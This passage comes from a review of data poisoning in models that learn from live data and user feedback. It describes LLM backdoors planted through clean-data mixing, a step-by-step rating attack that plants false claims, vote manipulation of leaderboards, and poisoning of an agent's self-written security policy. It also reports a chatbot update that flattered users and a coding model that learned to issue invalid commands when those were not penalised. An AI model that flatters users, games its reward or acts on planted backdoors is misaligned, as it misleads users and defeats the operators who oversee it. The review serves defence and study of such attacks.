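If the poisoned share of the stream falls by a factor of 100, a linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong to get the same effect, while a model that learns a quadratic feature needs one only about three times as strong. In the simplest linear case, poisoning with share ε and trigger strength α shifts the trigger's weight in proportion to εα. The trigger multiplies that weight by α again at test time, so its effect is proportional to εα². With a learned quadratic feature, the effect is proportional to εα⁴. Small networks trained on images also needed weaker triggers when they learned their own features.

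Under these formulas, if the number of poisoned samples stays fixed and the amount of clean data grows 20-fold, the trigger has to be about twice as strong. They therefore do not predict that a constant number of poisoned samples is enough for a given trigger. The theory is compatible with the pretraining results if the triggers in those experiments were already stronger than necessary.

### Attacks without a trigger

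If the attacker wants to change the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, clean data directly counteract the poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short, harmless-looking answers written by another model that had been told to love a target, such as Catholicism. They removed every visible reference to the target, but the trained models still named it as their favourite far more often.

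In this attack, the outcome depended on the share of poisoned samples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples. A contributor to *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suspects that the clean data are "pushing back" against the poison. That fits the argument about the average, though the test is modest because the datasets differ only twofold in size.

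*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies a similar aim at much lower shares. The poison was comments in public online discussions that favoured one of two rival entities. A 65-million-parameter model chose the favoured entity 55.3% of the time without poison, 58.3% at a share of 0.001%, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. Clean instruction tuning then removed more than half of the shift at 0.1%, and a larger fraction in bigger models.

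General damage also depends on the share. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that when random poison replaces part of the training text, perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of ε. The exponent depends on the model's size and how long it has trained.

### Clean data that create a backdoor

An attack can even require clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the trained copy responded in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael. It still answered everyone else in English.

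In another test, the dataset stayed at 30,000 lists while the poisoned share varied. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and 0% when all of them were. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of updates produced no German, so longer training does not explain the effect.

The effect also appeared in several other settings. In one, archaic bird names made a model talk like someone from the 19th century. In another, examples of cheating on tasks, together with a prompt that asked for cheating, made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions when given that prompt. A separate experiment trained a small image classifier on digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch and the wrong label 7, then tested whether the patch affected other digits.

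| Trained behaviour, with the trigger present | Poison alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Image classifier labels other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues propose ambiguity as the explanation. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model could link German to either. It links German mostly to the task, because that takes a smaller change in its parameters, and the effect does not show in ordinary conversation. In clean lists, the same task appears without any link to German, so the name is the only remaining explanation for the German.

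They express this in a regression model with P poisoned and C clean examples, where the fraction of the behaviour that carries over to conversations with the trigger is

1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poisoned task. The constants a and c describe how strongly regularisation resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples on their own transmit 3% of the behaviour. They transmit 63% with 5,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000. But 100 poisoned examples transmit at most about 6%, however many clean examples there are.

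The experiments agree with the main features of this formula. Removing the names from the prompts eliminated the German answers, as did replacing the clean lists with general instruction data. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. The formula does not explain why Gemma learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data.

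The effect may be weaker in simple online learners. The German backdoor disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, with plain stochastic gradient descent. At very low poisoned shares, more clean data also reduced the effect once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. For an operator who screens data, the main consequence is that a batch can look harmless when tested alone but become harmful in the full stream.

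### A burst and a trickle with the same share

The timing of the poisoned samples matters, and neither their share nor their number measures it. A late burst can control a learner with a constant step size even if the overall share is small.

The order of the data also mattered when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the data. Those placed at the start mostly failed because clean training followed. Placing 100 or more at the end worked about as well as spreading them evenly if the step size was constant, but failed if the step size shrank towards zero. Wang and Chaudhuri had found the same dependence on step size in small classifiers.

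Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, object to counting samples for a practical reason. Someone who can post ten poisoned messages can often post ten thousand at little extra cost, for example from several accounts. They therefore limit the attacker's time, using the date on which each sample became available:

- Earliness is the time from the first poisoned sample to the end of data collection.
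- Duration is the time from the first poisoned sample to the last.

If an attacker is active from March to May and the operator collects data until the end of December, the earliness is ten months (March to December) and the duration is three (March to May). During those three months, the attacker may add or remove any number of samples. The main assumption is that the attacker cannot backdate samples, though it can delay a clean one by blocking it and resubmitting it later.

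Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new classifier every month on the latest n months of data and takes a majority vote of the latest k classifiers. With n = 1 and k = 24, each poisoned month can corrupt at most one vote. If the vote for a message is 20 to 4, an attacker has to switch eight votes to force a tie, so a seven-month attack cannot change the result. With n = 3, each month of data affects three classifiers, and the same vote is safe only against attacks of up to five months.

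The method's test used 91,329 news headlines in 41 categories. With n = 1 and k = 24, the method guaranteed correct answers on a sizable part of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier or lasted up to 6–9 months. The extra votes reduced accuracy only a little, although older classifiers fit current news less well.

An attacker who supplies a fixed share of the stream indefinitely defeats this guarantee, because every classifier then trains on some poisoned samples. Assuming a time-limited attack is reasonable when the attacker will eventually lose access, as with a stolen account.

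### Which measure fits which aim

| Attacker's aim | Most useful measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shift an estimate, a general preference or overall accuracy | Share within the learner's memory | All clean samples pull against the poison |
| Cause errors on one kind of input | Share among samples of that kind | Mainly similar clean samples correct the errors |
| Plant a backdoor with a trigger that clean data lack | Number of poisoned samples before the learner forgets them | Clean samples correct the trigger only indirectly |
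| Any of these, with temporary access | Earliness and duration | The attacker can send many samples while access lasts |

When a model trains only once, the number of poisoned samples is usually a better predictor of whether a backdoor succeeds than their share. The share also matters when a model keeps learning, because new poisoned samples must arrive faster than clean training erases the effect of the old ones. An attacker who controls only 0.001% of the stream still delivers 250 poisoned samples in every 25 million. In a service that learns from a million samples a day, that takes 25 days, so such a small share protects the model only if clean training erases the trigger in less than 25 days.

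## Evidence from systems that learn from live traffic and user feedback

Companies that describe attacks on their live systems tend to report the number of campaigns or accounts but not the attacker's share of the training data. Laboratory studies measure the effect of a known share, but the researchers choose that share. The evidence on how large a share an attacker can control in practice is therefore mostly indirect.

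### Campaigns against spam filters

Webmail providers let anyone with an account mark a message as "spam" or "not spam", and their filters learn from these votes. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes let the spammers' servers keep sending for longer. The researchers' detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

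Gmail has faced the same attack. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large attempts to skew its spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate. These incidents show that attackers can gather many accounts and will use them against a learner, but Bursztein does not say what share of the reports was false, how often the filter updated or how far the attacks skewed it.

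### How a few accounts can supply many samples

An attacker's share of the samples can be far larger than its share of the users. If a fraction a of the accounts is hostile, and each hostile account sends m times as many samples as an ordinary one, then

ε = am / (am + 1 − a)

With one hostile account in a thousand and m = 100, ε is 9.1%.

Most users give no feedback. Suppose a service has a million users, and 10,000 of them rate one answer each on a given day. An attacker with 100 accounts that submit ten ratings each would supply 1,000 of the 11,000 ratings, or 9.1%, with only 0.01% of the accounts. The share can be higher on a narrow topic. If only 50 of the honest ratings concern the attacker's target topic, 100 hostile ratings would make up two thirds of the ratings on that topic.

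A limit of one rating per account would cut the attacker's overall share in this example to about 1%. The attacker would then need 1,000 accounts instead of 100 to get back to 9.1%. Bursztein recommends either a limit of this kind or weights that decline as an account submits more reports. For example, if an account's k-th report has weight 1/k, a thousand reports from one account together have about 7.5 times the weight of the first.

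Such limits raise the attacker's costs but do not keep its share of the stream fixed, because it can buy more accounts. According to Bursztein, the widespread use of rate limits is a major reason for the active black market in accounts and IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet). The 1.1 million suspicious webmail accounts show how large the supply can be.

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks language models by visitors' votes on their answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that an attacker could alter the ranking with only roughly a thousand votes in an offline simulation without bot protection. The site hides which model wrote each answer, but the attacker could identify the model with more than 95% accuracy and then vote for or against it every time. The researchers worked with the site's developers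 to add defences.

### Products that learn from their users

The well-known case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its users, is weak evidence about data poisoning because some of its offensive messages were repeated on request rather than learned. Microsoft released Tay in March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging services, where anyone could talk to it, and it began to post racist messages in less than a day. Microsoft called this a "coordinated attack". CNN (2016) reported that Tay would repeat anything a user wrote after the words "repeat after me".

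OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a better documented failure that involved no attacker. An update made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulsive plans. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Removing every hostile account would not have prevented this, since the ratings came from ordinary users.

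Coding assistants learn from feedback much faster. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on the suggestions that users accept or reject. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. An attacker would have to send about 4 million requests a day to hold a 1% share of that traffic, but only 4,000 to hold 0.001%. High volume therefore protects much better against an attack that has to shift an average than against a backdoor that needs a few hundred samples.

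Cursor's larger model, Composer, learns in a similar way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a filter that backfired, though they report no attack. Training originally discarded every example in which the model issued an invalid command to a software tool. The model was therefore never penalized for such commands, and it began to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

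### Laboratory attacks through user ratings

*AI Integrity* (2026) names thumbs-up ratings as a possible route for poisoning commercial models, without citing a case. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested the idea in the laboratory. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate answers but cannot write the answers. To get a false statement into the training data, the attacker proceeds as follows:

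1. Ask the model to flip a coin and to give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails.
2. Give a thumbs-up when the model produces the false statement and a thumbs-down when it produces the true one.
3. Wait for the provider to train the model on its users' ratings.

The coin flip matters because training can only reinforce answers the model sometimes gives, and has little effect on answers it always gives. GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of trials, close to the ideal of 50%.

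The researchers then simulated the provider's update on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 rated answers they used. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5% before the update, and chose false financial news 81% of the time, up from 34%. This experiment changed the language model itself, whereas the HelpSteer experiment trained a small separate model to predict ratings.

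As with the backdoors from pretraining, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 clean ones, a share of about 1%, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the clean ratings, which concern other subjects, hardly counteract the poison. If a provider collected a million ratings, the same 100 would make up 0.01% of them, far below any share tested.

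The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False claims about the animal and the financial news did not appear in its answers even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 ratings. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, they appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to induce. When the attacker supplied 10% of the ratings, 60% of the model's programs switched off a check that confirms a website's identity. The researchers suspect that reinforcing something the model already knows how to do is easier than overriding its knowledge.

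The training method also made a large difference. Most of the tests used a method that learns from single ratings. With another common method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the 10% attack had an effect of only 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open answers. The gap between the methods suggests that the choice of method could be a partial defence, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable.

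Some systems store what they learn as written rules instead of adjusting a model's parameters, and a single poisoned sample can be enough to harm them. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) tested an AI agent that develops its own security policy from experience. After one poisoned episode, the agent completed only 18 of 50 legitimate tasks that involved memberships and invitations, compared with all 50 before. It still completed every unrelated task and resisted the attacks that the policy was meant to stop.

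### A firewall that learns from its visitors

A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website. *WAPP* (2026) presents a system that learns from live traffic what each field of a website normally contains, and then blocks everything else. A page-number field, for example, should contain only digits. Any visitor can contribute to the training data if the existing firewall lets their request through.

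The researchers first tested learning without protection, on the username field of a practice website. They mixed poisoned requests with 990 clean ones and measured the poisoned share as a fraction of the final training set, which is ε as used here.

| Share ε | Poisoned requests | Later attacks that the learned rule let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
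| 1% | 10 | 100% |

*WAPP* rates the rule as "degraded" at an attacker share of 0.2% and "broken" at 0.5%. Attacks on the centroid detector tested on web traffic in 2010 succeeded only with a share of at least 5%. The unprotected firewall is easier to poison because it learns a list of permitted characters instead of an average. A few requests can add a character to the list, and later clean requests do not remove it.

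The defence uses up to seven signals to decide what to trust. The system can:

- discard requests that the existing firewall flags, and ban their source after three flags
- discard requests that the website answers with an error
- require at least 50 different IP addresses before it learns a rule
- require at least 50 requests
- require traffic spread over at least 12 hours
- limit the number of requests per IP address
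- permit a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the observed values

In a test where 116 of 1,196 requests (9.7%) were poisoned, the full set of signals reduced the fraction of attacks let through from 35% to 9%, and the fraction of rules that let through at least one attack from 73% to 11%. *WAPP* combines the two fractions into a resilience score, which rose from 53% to 90%.

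The 90% requirement for special characters contributed most. If a character appears in a fraction p of clean values and the system requires a fraction f, an attacker who puts the character in every poisoned value needs a share of at least

ε = (f − p) / (1 − p)

With p = 0 and f = 90%, the attacker has to supply 90% of all values, whereas a handful of requests was enough without this requirement. The requirement also stopped an attacker who spread poison over 60 IP addresses and more than 12 hours to satisfy the other conditions. In those tests, the attacker's chosen character never appeared in more than half of the values.

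The requirement also blocks many legitimate users. In one test it rejected 28 of 43 genuine usernames because few of them contained the same punctuation. When set at 10%, it rejected none and still stopped all 13 real attacks, but the formula implies that an attacker would then need only a 10% share to add a new character. A share of about 3% would be enough if the character already appeared in 7% of clean values, as the slash did in comments on one test site.

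The limit per IP address added nothing in any of these tests. That may be only because the tests used little poison, since a limit of 30 requests has no effect on sources that send fewer. All the traffic was artificial, so the study does not show how often real visitors would try to poison such a firewall.

### A poisoning rate of 100%

The highest poisoning rate in the literature on live data streams, 100%, can be misleading. It comes from *Online AutoML*, the study of connected devices, where the rate is the fraction of training samples that the researchers altered. At 100% (ε = 1), the learner receives no clean samples. The two main attack levels, 40% and 100%, are far above the few per cent at which most of the theory becomes interesting. The alterations were random: a wrong label, or a shift of each feature by up to 10% of its range.

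About 94.2% of the test data belong to one class, so a model that always predicts that class has an accuracy of 0.942 and an F1 score of 0.914. Several of the learners have exactly these scores without any poisoning. Under label flipping, the best F1 score for adversarial training is 0.904, slightly worse than always predicting that class.

Another odd result is that the learner reached an accuracy of 0.906 with every label flipped. The defence itself may explain this. Adversarial training adds a second copy of each sample, altered by the same attack. When there are two classes and every label is already wrong, flipping the label again makes it correct. With no poison, the defence added wrong labels to correct data, and the same learner's accuracy was only 0.112. This suggests that the method depended on the attack instead of resisting it.

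The study also tested detectors for sudden changes in a stream. In one run with noise in 40% of the samples, the most sensitive detector raised 24 alarms, and only one coincided with a poisoned sample. Under label flipping, no alarms coincided with poisoned samples.

### Checks before release, and rollback

Clipping, trimming and the certificates for adaptive attackers all take the attacker's share as given. Limits on each source help keep that share low, and monitoring can show when the limits fail. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests tracking how fast ratings arrive and whether they shift suddenly, such as a 400% increase in five-star ratings from a single region. An attacker who submits ratings slowly from accounts in many places would be harder to notice.

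Operators can run a separate check using clean data that never enter training. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of typical attacks and normal content that every new version must classify correctly before release. Cursor also tests each new version of Composer before release. Such a check works however the poison got in, but only for behaviour the test data cover. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, scores on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60% while the model adopted false claims. OpenAI's tests before release looked good because none measured flattery, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

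An operator can also compare each new version with the previous one, but that comparison alone can miss a slow attack. If the operator accepts a loss of up to half a percentage point per update and updates every five hours, accuracy can fall by 2.4 points a day while every update passes the check. A fixed minimum score on the golden dataset would stop this decline. Each kind of input should have its own minimum, because an attack on one that makes up 2% of the test data can lower the overall score by at most two points.

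Rollback replaces the current model with an earlier version, removing damage that clean training might take weeks to undo. OpenAI finished releasing its flattering update on Friday, April 25, 2025, and recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours. A service that releases a new version every five hours would produce about 14 versions in three days, so it has to keep old versions for at least as long as a problem can go unnoticed. It also has to remove the poisoned samples from its stored data, or the next round of training may bring the damage back. A hidden backdoor may go unnoticed and so never prompt a rollback.
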